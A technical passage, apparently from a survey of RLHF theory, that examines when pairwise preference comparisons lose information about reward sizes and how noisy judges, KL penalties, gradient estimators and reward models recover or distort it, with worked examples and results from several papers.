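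Theorem 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues applies to every algorithm that relies on comparisons, so a better algorithm of this kind would not solve the problem. The proof takes any such algorithm and constructs a case where that algorithm performs badly.

1. Divide the prompts at random into k groups, where k is about √m. Since there are so many prompts, every category contains a roughly equal share of each group, however post-training sorts the prompts.
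2. Let the prompts in group i rank capability i first and the remaining capabilities in a fixed order. The algorithm receives all these rankings and returns a trained model.
3. In each category, the trained model must give at least one of the first k capabilities a probability of 1/k or less. Call this the neglected capability.
4. Now choose the utilities. For prompts in the category that rank the neglected capability first, it is worth almost 1 and the others almost 0. For all other prompts in the category, every capability is worth almost exactly 1/m, with tiny differences that preserve the ranking.

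These utilities are consistent with every comparison the algorithm received, so it could not have used the comparisons to identify where the stakes were high. With m = 100 and k = 10, a tenth of the prompts in each category are high-stakes, and the trained model applies the right capability to them at most a tenth of the time. Its average utility is at most about 0.019, with 0.01 from the high-stakes prompts and 0.009 from the rest. A model that always used the neglected capability would reach 0.109, nearly six times as much.

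A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method achieves. The theorem shows that distortion is at least of order √m, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and unlimited computing power. The bound still holds if the utilities of the m capabilities must add up to 1 for every prompt, which prevents one prompt from counting for more than another overall. The best method's distortion is at most m, because ignoring the judge and picking capabilities uniformly at random always achieves at least 1/m of the best average.

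Distortion comes from voting theory, where it measures how much voters can lose because ballots record only their rankings. In most applications to RLHF, the voters are people with different tastes. Zhao and colleagues instead treat prompts as voters, capabilities as candidates and categories as electoral districts, so their result holds even if one person makes every comparison.

### Do comparisons penalise backtracking?

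Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking is a compromise candidate in practice. A model backtracks when it stops partway through a solution to recheck or redo a step. This makes answers longer and is usually unnecessary. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in answers to ten questions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and found that most instances corrected no real error. Their explanation is that a model cannot reliably tell when it has made a mistake, so it has to backtrack often to catch the errors that matter.

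To see how this habit affects the labels, they generated ten answers to each of a set of questions from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks. They kept only correct answers and paired one that contained backtracking with one that didn't. A language model, again Gemini 2.0 Pro, chose the better answer in each pair in place of a human annotator. It received either detailed instructions based on those for InstructGPT's labelers or a brief request to pick the better solution.

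| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: direct / backtracking | MATH: direct / backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Detailed | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Brief | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest of each kind | Brief | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |

The direct answer won more often in every row, including those that limited the difference in length. This evidence is only suggestive. The LiveBench percentages are all consistent with a sample of 27 pairs. If that was the sample size, the first result is 14 wins against 11, which could easily be chance. The detailed instructions also tell the annotator to mark down long or rambling answers. Human labelers might choose differently, and the researchers did not train a model on these preferences to see whether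 its accuracy fell.

The annotator isn't necessarily making a mistake, either. If two answers are both correct, the shorter one may be better. The experiment left out the questions where backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong, and a careful judge would prefer backtracking on those. Suppose that both methods succeed on 90% of prompts, where the direct answer is better by 0.05, and that only backtracking succeeds on the other 10%, where it is better by 1. The direct method wins nine comparisons out of ten, but always backtracking scores 0.055 higher on average. If the direct answer were better by 0.2 on the 90% instead, the direct method would score 0.08 higher on average, though every comparison would have the same result as before.

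### When the order is enough

Sizes don't matter if the policy can choose the best response to every prompt separately. For any policy π,

V(π) ≤ E[max r(x, y)],

where the maximum is over the responses y to each prompt x. A policy that always gives the top-ranked response reaches this limit, and exact comparisons are enough to find that response. The argument has two conditions. First, the outcomes must be fixed, so that choosing a response also determines its reward. Action a in the example of Wang and colleagues violates this condition. Second, the choice on one prompt must not restrict the choices on others, as it does for the two models in Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

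Wang and colleagues use the von Neumann winner to analyse the case of fixed outcomes. The von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly randomised, that is preferred to every other policy at least half the time. It is also the optimal policy if the judge compares latent utilities and each action always has the same result. This is useful because the von Neumann winner depends only on how often each option is preferred to each other option.

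An order can sometimes determine which of two policies is better even when neither is optimal. Suppose that, for a single prompt and for each possible output, policy P is at least as likely as policy Q to produce something at least that good. Then P's average is at least as high as Q's under every set of scores with the same order. This condition doesn't hold in either direction between the coin flip over A and C and always producing B, because the coin flip gives something worse than B half the time, while always producing B never gives C. With several prompts, P must meet the condition on each of them, since a small failure on one prompt could outweigh the gains on all the others.

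Comparisons are also enough when the better answer is always better by the same amount. If each answer is either right or wrong and every error matters equally, the number of wins minus the number of losses is proportional to the difference in average reward. Comparisons are also enough if the developer wants a new model to beat the old one as often as possible, since they measure that directly.

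### The KL penalty brings sizes back

RLHF does not usually try to give the top-ranked response every time, because the KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model π₀. For one prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible outputs. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

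λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)].

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy.

Each output's probability thus depends on the size of its reward. Take the two sets of rewards from the coin-flip example, with a starting model that gives A, B and C equally often and λ = 1.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
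|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | Below 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 15% | 40% | 45% |

The judge's ranking is the same in both rows, and there is only one prompt with fixed outcomes. Without the penalty, the best policy in both cases would be to give C every time. With the penalty, training for the wrong row can be worse than not training. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1.1, the penalised value is about 0.81 for the best policy and 0.70 for the starting model. The policy trained for rewards of 0, 1 and 10 has a value close to zero, because it incurs a large penalty for avoiding B, which is almost as good as C.

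A developer can adjust λ to correct an error in the overall scale of the rewards, but no choice of λ corrects the ratio between the gaps. The gap between B and C is nine times as large as the gap between A and B in the first row, but only a tenth as large in the second.

The penalty also creates trade-offs between prompts. Suppose that each of two prompts has two outputs, which the starting model gives equally often, and that λ = 1. If the rewards differ by 3 on the first prompt and by 0.1 on the second, the best policy gives the better output 95% of the time on the first and 52% of the time on the second. An exact judge reports one clear winner on each prompt, so the developer can't learn from the comparisons that the first answer should change more. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a KL penalty is equivalent to allowing only models within a certain distance of the starting model, so changing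 the model more on one prompt leaves less room to change it on the rest. As λ approaches zero, this limit disappears and the order is enough again.

### How realistic the worst cases are

The impossibility proofs use pairs of problems designed to look identical, so they don't show how often an order misleads in practice. Comparing the mean and the median gives some idea. For randomly drawn prompts, we can sample one answer from a new policy and one from an old policy, then subtract the old answer's reward from the new one's. The new policy wins most of the comparisons if the median difference is positive, but it has the higher average reward only if the mean difference is positive. When the differences are spread symmetrically, the mean equals the median, so counting wins identifies the better policy.

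Counting wins becomes unreliable when the differences are skewed, with many small gains and a few large losses or the reverse. The medical error and backtracking examples are both skewed in this way. The problem should therefore be most serious where rare mistakes do great harm, and mild where most differences are stylistic and roughly equal in importance.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a training run. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 prompts outside the training data. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. The gains were therefore uneven, though the trade-offs may have been avoidable, because a longer run or a larger model might have improved all the prompts. The loss also measures how well the model separates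 the preferred response from the other one, not the quality of what it writes.

In another of their experiments, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and also stated which model they preferred overall. In 83% of 401 cases, training on the comparisons with DPO favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other. The comparisons were usually a good guide to overall preference, but three prompts are unlikely to include the rare failures that cause the most trouble.

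The √m bound depends on a more artificial assumption. Its proof divides prompts into groups at random, so nothing about a prompt indicates which capability it needs. Real prompts contain clues, and a model can often detect that a long logic puzzle needs more checking than a request for a synonym. The paper's full bound partly reflects this. Up to constants, it is the smaller of √m and √(N/D), where N is the number of prompts and D measures how finely the model can learn to sort them. As D grows, the guaranteed loss shrinks. For a fixed model, though, there are so many possible prompts that √(N/D) is rarely the smaller term, and the main question is whether prompts that look alike to the model really have such different needs.

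Real judges, unlike the exact judge, make errors. These errors can partly reveal the sizes of reward differences, which an exact ranking leaves out, but Zhao and colleagues prove that under some patterns of error the loss can be just as severe as with an exact judge.

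## How inconsistent answers reveal the size of a preference, and at what cost

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Suppose again that outputs A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 10 in one case, and 0, 1 and 1.1 in another. A faultless judge gives the same answers in both cases. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1 prefers B to A about 73% of the time in both, but prefers C to B more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and only 52% of the time in the second. A developer who asks this judge to compare B and C a hundred times will almost certainly learn which case is true, and therefore whether the coin flip between A and C is better than B.

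Mistakes help with averages for the same reason. In an earlier example, a change to the policy raised the reward by 0.1 on 60 of 100 prompts and lowered it by 1 on the other 40, so the average fell by 0.34. The table shows how often different judges would prefer the new policy's answers.

| Judge | 60 improved prompts | 40 worsened prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |
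| τ = 0.1 | 73% | below 0.01% | 43.9% |
| τ = 1 | 52% | 27% | 42.3% |
| τ = 10 | 50% | 48% | 49.2% |

Only the exact judge favours the new policy. The other judges detect a loss of 1 more reliably than a gain of 0.1, so large differences count for more in their totals.

### Turning a win rate into a gap

If p is the probability that the judge prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula can be solved for the gap in utility:

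u(A) − u(B) = τ log[p / (1 − p)].

A win rate of 73% corresponds to a gap of τ, 88% to 2τ and 95% to 3τ. The gap can also be recovered from the win rate under any other strictly increasing link function, but not under the exact judge's, where every positive gap gives a win rate of 100%.

The developer knows only the observed share of wins, and putting that share into the formula gives a biased estimate of the gap. If the judge happens to choose A every time, the estimate is infinite. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, point out that no fixed number of comparisons removes the bias. The average of any estimate based on m answers is a polynomial in p, and the logarithm above isn't one.

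Their solution is to let the number of comparisons vary. The developer repeats the question until the answer changes. If the judge chose A k times before first choosing B, the estimate of the gap is

τ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

and if the run consisted of Bs, the estimate is the same number with a minus sign. Three As followed by a B give 1.83τ. The method works because

log[p / (1 − p)] = Σ [pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ] / m,

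where m runs over all positive whole numbers and pᵐ is the probability that the first m answers are all A. The estimate includes the term 1/m exactly when the run lasts that long, so on average it equals the gap. Its cost depends on how soon the judge slips. The average number of comparisons is 3 for two equally good options, about 150 for a gap of 5τ and about 22,000 for a gap of 10τ.

When reward gaps are large, a developer who wants the average reward has to convert each prompt's win rate to a reward gap before averaging. Suppose a new policy gains 5 on one prompt in four and loses 1 on the other three, with τ = 1. Its average reward is 0.5 higher, yet it wins only 45% of the comparisons, because a win rate cannot rise above 100% to reflect the size of the large gain. Converting each win rate first gives the correct average, but it requires many judgments of the same pair of responses.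 RLHF datasets usually contain only one or a few per pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across prompts.

### When the curve is unknown, or of the wrong kind

The conversion also requires the right link function. Wang and colleagues prove (Lemma 2) that if the link is unknown, the optimal policy can be impossible to determine even from perfectly measured win rates. As in their example for exact comparisons, action b always leads to state s₂, and action a leads to s₁ or s₃ at random. The judge prefers s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time. Both the logistic curve with τ = 1 and a bent line fit these figures. The bent line rises steadily up to a gap of 0.3 and about half as steeply after that.

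| Link function | Utilities of s₁, s₂, s₃ | Average utility of a | Average utility of b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 | b |
| Bent line | 0.2, 0, −0.3 | 0.005 | 0 | a |

The averages assume that action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61. The paper gives this probability as 0.39, which would make b better under both curves, but swapping the two probabilities restores the intended result. Action a is better than b if the odds of reaching s₁ exceed the ratio of the loss from s₃ to the gain from s₁. The odds are 0.61/0.39, or 1.56, and the ratio is 1.64 under the logistic curve and 1.5 under the bent line, so a is better only under the bent line.

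The data allow one check on the curve, because the gap between s₁ and s₃ must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Wang and colleagues chose the bent line to pass this check. More states would provide more checks and rule out many curves.

Even a known curve may reveal the wrong quantity. In their Theorem 3.4, Zhao and colleagues assume that utilities are positive and that the judge chooses in proportion to them:

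P(A ≻ B) = u(A) / [u(A) + u(B)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model with log u in place of u. The judge prefers a utility of 0.9 to one of 0.3 three times out of four, and prefers 0.09 to 0.03 just as often. Win rates therefore reveal the ratios of utilities within a prompt, but not their absolute size. This leaves an unknown multiplier for each prompt, which can change the best compromise between prompts, whereas the usual version of the model leaves only an unknown added constant, which doesn't affect that compromise.

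The resulting loss can be so large that the judge's answers are practically useless. Suppose a model has to treat all prompts alike and has 100 capabilities, each of which works on its own hundredth of the prompts and is almost useless elsewhere. The win rates are the same whichever hundredth has the high stakes. The trained model must use at least one capability no more than 1% of the time. If the high stakes are on that capability's prompts, the model achieves only about a hundredth of the best possible average. Zhao and colleagues prove that with m capabilities, distortion is at least of order m for any algorithm, which is no better than choosing capabilities at random.

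The noisy judge provides more information than an exact judge, but this bound is higher than the exact judge's √m because it allows some prompts to be inherently harder than others. The √m bound holds even if the utilities for each prompt must add up to 1. Under that restriction, the ratios would determine the utilities completely.

### Small steps make the curve straight

The shape of the curve stops mattering if all the gaps are small. Close to zero, a smooth link function is almost a straight line,

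P(A ≻ B) ≈ 1/2 + γ[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ is its slope at zero, equal to 1/(4τ) in the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging preserves a straight-line relationship, so the average win rate differs from one half by γ times the average gain. For the judge with τ = 10 in the first table, this predicts a win rate of 0.5 − 0.34/40, or 49.15%, which is almost exactly the true figure.

Chen and colleagues build on this fact. They define the comparison gradient G(x) as the rate at which the probability of preferring x to a nearby point changes as that point moves away from x. They prove that

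G(x) = γ∇f(x),

and that this also holds when f is an average and each comparison uses only one randomly drawn prompt. In their earlier pair of problems, the two functions were 3z and −z in version 1, and z and −3z in version 2. A small increase h in z makes the judge prefer the new point with probability 1/2 − 3γh on the first function of version 1 and 1/2 + γh on the second, which averages to 1/2 − γh. In version 2 the average is 1/2 + γh. The two versions now give different answers, and the developer doesn't need to know the link function to tell them apart.

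Lemma 2 is consistent with this result because its three states are a fixed distance apart. The developer can't bring them closer, and at those distances both curves are no longer close to straight. With small steps, the only unknown is γ, which changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

To estimate G(x), the algorithm draws a random direction u of length 1 and a random prompt, and the judge compares x with x + hu on that prompt. One comparison gives

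ĝ = (d / 2h) · C · u,

where C is 1 if the judge prefers x and −1 if the judge prefers x + hu. The final estimate averages many of these. Unlike the corresponding average for an exact judge, this one is longer on steep slopes, because the judge makes fewer mistakes there.

The estimate needs many comparisons because a smaller h reduces one source of error but increases the other. Curvature causes a bias proportional to h, so a mean squared error of ε² requires h to be of order ε. But when h is small, each answer is close to a coin toss, and the variance of one ĝ can be as high as d²/(4h²). Averaging out that variance takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons. If the curvature of f also changes gradually, the bias is of order h², so h can be larger and the number of comparisons falls to order d²/ε³. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε⁴ is 100 million, ignoring constant factors. With an exact judge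 and a fixed objective, fewer than 1,500 comparisons could find the direction of a gradient with 100 components.

No method based on comparisons can improve on these orders, even if it is given the link function. Chen and colleagues prove this with functions whose slopes at x differ by about ε but whose values become equal again a short distance away. If the gradient can change by at most L per unit of distance, that distance can be as short as about ε/L, so the functions never differ by more than about ε²/L. Detecting a bias of size b in a coin takes about 1/b² tosses, so a bias of about ε² takes about 1/ε⁴. Estimating the gradient is only one step of an optimisation, and Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about d²/ε⁶ comparisons in all to find a point where the comparison gradient has length at most ε.

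Averaging depends on γ being the same for every prompt. Suppose the judge in version 1 is four times as erratic on the first function as on the second. The slopes of 3 and −1 then enter the average as 0.75 and −1, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

The slope at zero must also be positive. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) studies fixed convex objectives and judges whose advantage over guessing shrinks roughly in proportion to the gap raised to the power q. For the logistic curve, q = 1. If q = 3, halving the gap divides that advantage by eight. The paper's algorithm compares two points on opposite sides of the current one and takes a small step towards the winner. The table shows how many comparisons it needs to come within ε of the minimum, ignoring constants and the dependence on d.

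| Link function near zero | Convex objective | Strongly convex objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exact judge | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Logistic | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| q = 3 | 1/ε¹² | 1/ε⁶ |

For a fixed objective, then, inconsistency only makes optimisation harder. If f is an average, a judge with q = 3 is also misleading, because the average step in Saha and colleagues' method points along the gradient but has a length proportional to the gradient's length raised to the power q. If one prompt has a slope of 3 and four have a slope of −1, the average slope is −0.2. Cubing the slopes before averaging gives (27 − 4)/5 = 4.6, which has the opposite sign.

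### Small steps in text

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires the cost for each prompt to change smoothly with x. This is plausible when x is the noise behind a generated image or the settings of a robot's controller, but it isn't true when x is a language model's parameters. With the random draws held fixed, a tiny change in the parameters either leaves the text unchanged or changes a word, which may alter the rest of the answer and makes the reward jump. Chen and colleagues extend their method to functions with sharp corners, but not to functions with jumps.

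It is possible to work out what comparisons measure in this case. For one prompt, let

W(y) = Σ π(y′) F(r(y) − r(y′))

be the probability that output y beats a random output from the current policy π. When a slightly changed policy competes against π, its overall win rate changes at the rate at which probability moves towards outputs with a high W. The gradient of expected reward has the same form, with r(y) in place of W(y). The two gradients point in the same direction if all the reward gaps among the policy's likely outputs are small compared with τ, because W is then a straight-line function of r. Small changes to the parameters don't make those gaps small.

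When the gaps are large, the two gradients can point in opposite directions. Suppose the current policy always gives an answer worth 1, and a change would move some probability to riskier answers, which are worth 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The riskier answers average 2, so the change raises expected reward. At τ = 1, though, they win only 34% of comparisons with the current answer, so an algorithm that follows the win rate will avoid them. A developer could in principle separate the answers worth 20 from those worth 0 and convert each group's win rate into a reward gap. But an answer worth 20 loses to one worth 1 only about once in 180 million comparisons, so nobody could measure that gap directly.

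### Comparisons against noisy scores

Whether scores would require fewer queries than comparisons depends on the errors in the scores. Chen and colleagues note that estimating a gradient from noisy function values takes the same order of queries as their method, d²/ε⁴ or d²/ε³. By that standard, using a judge's comparisons doesn't take many more queries than using the same judge's noisy scores.

Chayti and colleagues measure comparisons against a better kind of score, in which both points share the same error. An examiner who marks two answers down by the same amount, for example, causes no error in the difference between them. The upper bound for comparisons is higher than the one for these scores by a factor of d/κ², where κ is the largest gap in value between the points the algorithm compares, divided by τ. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient,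 so most gaps are about √d times smaller than the largest. Scores with shared errors still measure these small gaps accurately, whereas every comparison adds fresh noise of order τ. A lower bound shows that the dependence on d and τ is unavoidable when τ is large, although the two bounds still differ in other quantities.

In the experiments, a computer simulated the judge. One task was to fit a neural network with 49 parameters to medical data. After 180,000 comparisons, the average error had fallen from 1.05 to 0.73. The corresponding method with direct access to the error reached 0.48 after 120,000 evaluations. As the number of parameters, d, rose from 25 to 769, the mean square of the gradient estimate, a measure of its random fluctuations, grew 951-fold. This is close to the 946-fold increase that growth in proportion to d² would give.

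Estimating the size of the gaps brought no clear benefit on this task. In a separate test with a less erratic judge, a method that used only the sign of each comparison had a slightly lower error (0.493) than the method that estimated gaps (0.503). This fits the theory for fixed objectives. On another fixed test function, however, some methods that used only order did clearly worse. Giving the algorithm the wrong link function, or a temperature wrong by a factor of two, changed the final error by at most 0.1. None of the tests averaged over prompts, which is where the size of the gaps matters most.

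### The best temperature

If the judge is too consistent, mistakes are too rare to measure, and if the judge is too erratic, they say little about the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, derive a bound that shows both effects. Their estimator takes the most recent m rankings, splits them into pairs, calculates the win rates and inverts the logistic curve. If utilities lie between −1 and 1 and don't change, its error is at most a quantity that shrinks like 1/√m, multiplied by

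τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)².

The table compares this factor with a direct calculation for a single pair whose utilities differ by 1. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is about τ²/[np(1 − p)]. The last column shows the n needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| τ | Win rate at a gap of 1 | Factor in the bound | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5 × 10⁷ | 22,000 |
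| 1 | 73% | 14 | 510 |
| 10 | 52% | 44 | 40,000 |

The bound is far too pessimistic at τ = 0.1, but the middle row does better than the extremes in both calculations. The variance formula gives a best temperature of about 0.42 for measuring a gap of 1. A judge at that temperature picks the better option 92% of the time, and about 230 comparisons are enough. The run-length method of Chayti and colleagues works best when the gap is about 1.5 times the temperature, which corresponds to a judge who is right 82% of the time. The earlier rough estimate for InstructGPT's labelers was 84%, so human inconsistency may be close to the useful range, if it follows the logistic curve at all.

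Liu and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible from a consistent judge in a setting where it is possible from an erratic one. An agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose utilities may change arbitrarily, and after each round it sees a ranking of all the actions by their average utility so far. It aims to do nearly as well per round as the best single action. If the judge's inconsistency, τ, is constant, an algorithm can achieve this over enough rounds. If τ is smaller than about 1/(T log T), where T is the number of rounds, changes in utility that matter to the agent leave the ranking unchanged, and no algorithm can guarantee this performance, up to logarithmic factors.

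### Large gaps look alike

Even at a good temperature, the judge's answers give little information about the size of a large gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, the weaker output wins about 67 times in 10,000 when the gap is 5 and about 25 times when it is 6. A developer needs about 2,700 comparisons to tell these two gaps apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way, but only about 50 to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1.

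Scores need far fewer answers to measure the gap. If the judge reported the gap itself with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, eleven reports would be enough to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a noisier judge, who perceives the gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8 and reports only whether the total is positive. If the same judge reported the total itself, 36 reports would distinguish the two gaps as well as 2,700 comparisons do.

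Each additional unit in the gap between two outputs multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e, or 2.7. Distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 takes roughly 400,000 comparisons. If three outputs of intermediate quality are evenly spaced between the two, the developer can instead measure four gaps of about 2.6 and add them up, which takes fewer than 3,000 comparisons in total.

The experiments by Chayti and colleagues show the same effect. When they made the judge 64 times more consistent but kept the distance between compared points fixed, a single estimate took about 30,000 comparisons. The 200,000 comparisons available were enough for only seven steps, and the network didn't improve. When the algorithm instead moved the points closer together to suit the more consistent judge, the final error was between 0.63 and 0.66. Both remedies keep the compared options close enough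 for the judge to answer inconsistently.

### Keeping the opponent close

Saturation also explains an exponential term in earlier theory for online RLHF, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training and people keep comparing them. Let R be the largest possible gap in reward, with τ = 1. The standard proofs bound the error in the estimated win rates, then convert it into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. At a gap of R, that slope is about e^(−R), so the number of samples needed for the proofs' guarantee grows exponentially with R. For R = 10, the conversion can multiply an error by about 22,000.

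Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this is a weakness of existing algorithms as well as of their proofs. Several of these algorithms compare each new answer with one from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answer is worth 0, the current policy's 9 and the best possible answer 10. The current policy's answer beats the starting model's 99.988% of the time and the best answer does so 99.995% of the time, so these comparisons hardly distinguish the two. Against another answer worth 9, they would win 50% and 73% of the time.

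Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. The starting model serves as the first opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, the policy generates one answer to each prompt and the opponent generates the other. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus that favours policies which might beat the opponent more often.
3. The algorithm draws at random from the policies produced during the interval, and this mixture becomes the next opponent.
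4. After about R intervals, the latest mixture is the final policy.

The proof first shows that if an answer is better than the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall from the best answer is at most 20R times the difference between its win rate and the best answer's against that opponent. This factor is proportional to R instead of exponential in R, but the bound helps only if the opponent is already good. The second part covers a poor opponent. The best answer beats it almost every time, so a policy that nearly matches the best answer's win rate must also win well over half its comparisons, which makes it better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. Each interval therefore raises the opponent's quality by a step, much as the intermediate outputs did in the calculation above, and about R steps are enough.

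The number of samples grows in proportion to R⁷/ε², where ε is now the permitted shortfall in average reward. This growth is not exponential in R, but the theorem does not guarantee fewer samples at moderate reward ranges because, ignoring constants, R⁷ falls below e^R only when R is above about 22. The theorem assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry curve. Its main version also assumes that win rates are a linear function of known features, and an appendix extends it to more general models.

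Mingyu Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human judges. They used a simplified training objective because the full one was too slow. They compared the results with those of an iterative version of DPO and of XPO, an earlier method that also encourages exploration.

| Measure after three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
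| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first on every measure, but its lead over XPO on the two win rates was less than one percentage point, and the paper's table has no error margins. SE-POPO's answers were also slightly longer than those of the other methods.

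A smaller experiment tested the choice of opponent more directly. It ran iterative DPO twice, once with both answers drawn from the current policy and once with one of them drawn from the starting model. After three rounds, the two policies beat the starting model at similar rates, 91% and 89%, but their average rewards differed much more. Between the second and third rounds, the average rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when the policy competed against itself, and only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the fixed opponent. (The table for this experiment swaps the two final rewards, but the paper's main results and text support this order.) Once the policy was beating the starting model nine times in ten, further wins against that model gave it little guidance on how to improve.

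## The reward model: turning comparisons back into scores

Repeated questions can reveal the size of a gap, but in RLHF most pairs get only one judgement, so the reward model has to estimate every size from single answers. Each training example consists of a prompt x, the output y_w that the labeler preferred and the rejected output y_l. The usual loss is

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons and σ is the logistic curve. Minimising this loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the reward function that makes the labelers' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1. During training, each comparison pushes the two scores apart, in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite answer. If the preferred output already leads by 3, that probability is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the probability is 0.95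 and the correction is much larger.

### Where the sizes come from

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, so it can't fit each pair separately. If it could, the loss on a pair judged once would keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew to infinity. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the only relevant difference is that one answer cites a source, and that labelers prefer the cited answer in 73% of them. Even if each pair was judged only once, the loss is lowest when a citation adds 1 to the score. If answers that avoid a factual error win 88% of another set of pairs, avoiding the error adds 2. The reward model then predicts that an answer with both advantages wins 95% of the time, even if the data contain no such pair.

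This estimate depends on the pairs being alike. Suppose a citation is worth 5 on half the prompts and nothing on the rest. Cited answers then win about 75% of the comparisons, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt assigns a citation a value of 1.1, although its average value is 2.5. The large values count for too little, as they do when a developer averages win rates before converting them.

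The estimate also depends on the link function. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve, which Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s. The choice hardly matters for moderate win rates. An advantage that wins 88% of the time is worth twice as much as one that wins 73% under the logistic curve, and 1.9 times as much under the normal curve. An advantage that wins 99.9% of the time is worth 6.9 times as much as the 73% one under the logistic curve, but only 5.0 times as much under the normal curve. If cited answers won every comparison, no finite value would minimise the loss under either curve.

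The loss contains only score differences between outputs for the same prompt, so it leaves each prompt's zero point undetermined. So a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. The undetermined zero points do no harm in training, but the scale has to be the same for every prompt, which requires τ to be the same as well. If labelers are twice as erratic on medical questions as on other topics, the fitted gaps on medical questions come out half as large as they should.

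In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this fitting step for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. They also cover longer rankings, which the InstructGPT researchers split into pairs before applying the logistic loss. If judges follow the Plackett–Luce model, fitting the split pairs converges to the right weights, even though the pairs aren't independent. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking also converges, with less random error in large samples.

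### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Wang and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that RLHF is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their preference-to-reward interface converts a judge's preferences into numerical rewards that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

1. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a fixed reference trajectory t₀, which a random policy produces.
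2. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory t, the interface checks whether all the remaining candidates nearly agree on r(t) − r(t₀). If they do, it returns that difference without consulting the judge.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares t with t₀ m times. The interface converts the win rate into a gap through the link function and returns the gap as the reward.
4. The interface discards the candidates that fit the measured gaps poorly.

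Suppose a robot earns one unknown amount for each cup it puts away and another for each plate. The judge compares a trajectory with one cup, and another with one plate, to a reference in which the robot does nothing. The interface can then work out the reward for putting away one cup and one plate without asking the judge again, however many times the robot does it.

Theorem 4 covers any learning algorithm that still works when every reward is off by up to g. If the algorithm needs a certain number of interactions with its environment when it receives true rewards, it needs no more with the interface. The number of human queries is of order

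d²/(α²g²),

ignoring logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible gaps, and d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many separate facts the judge must supply to settle the reward function. For a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of features. About d trajectories require questions, and the number of repetitions m is itself proportional to d, which gives the square.

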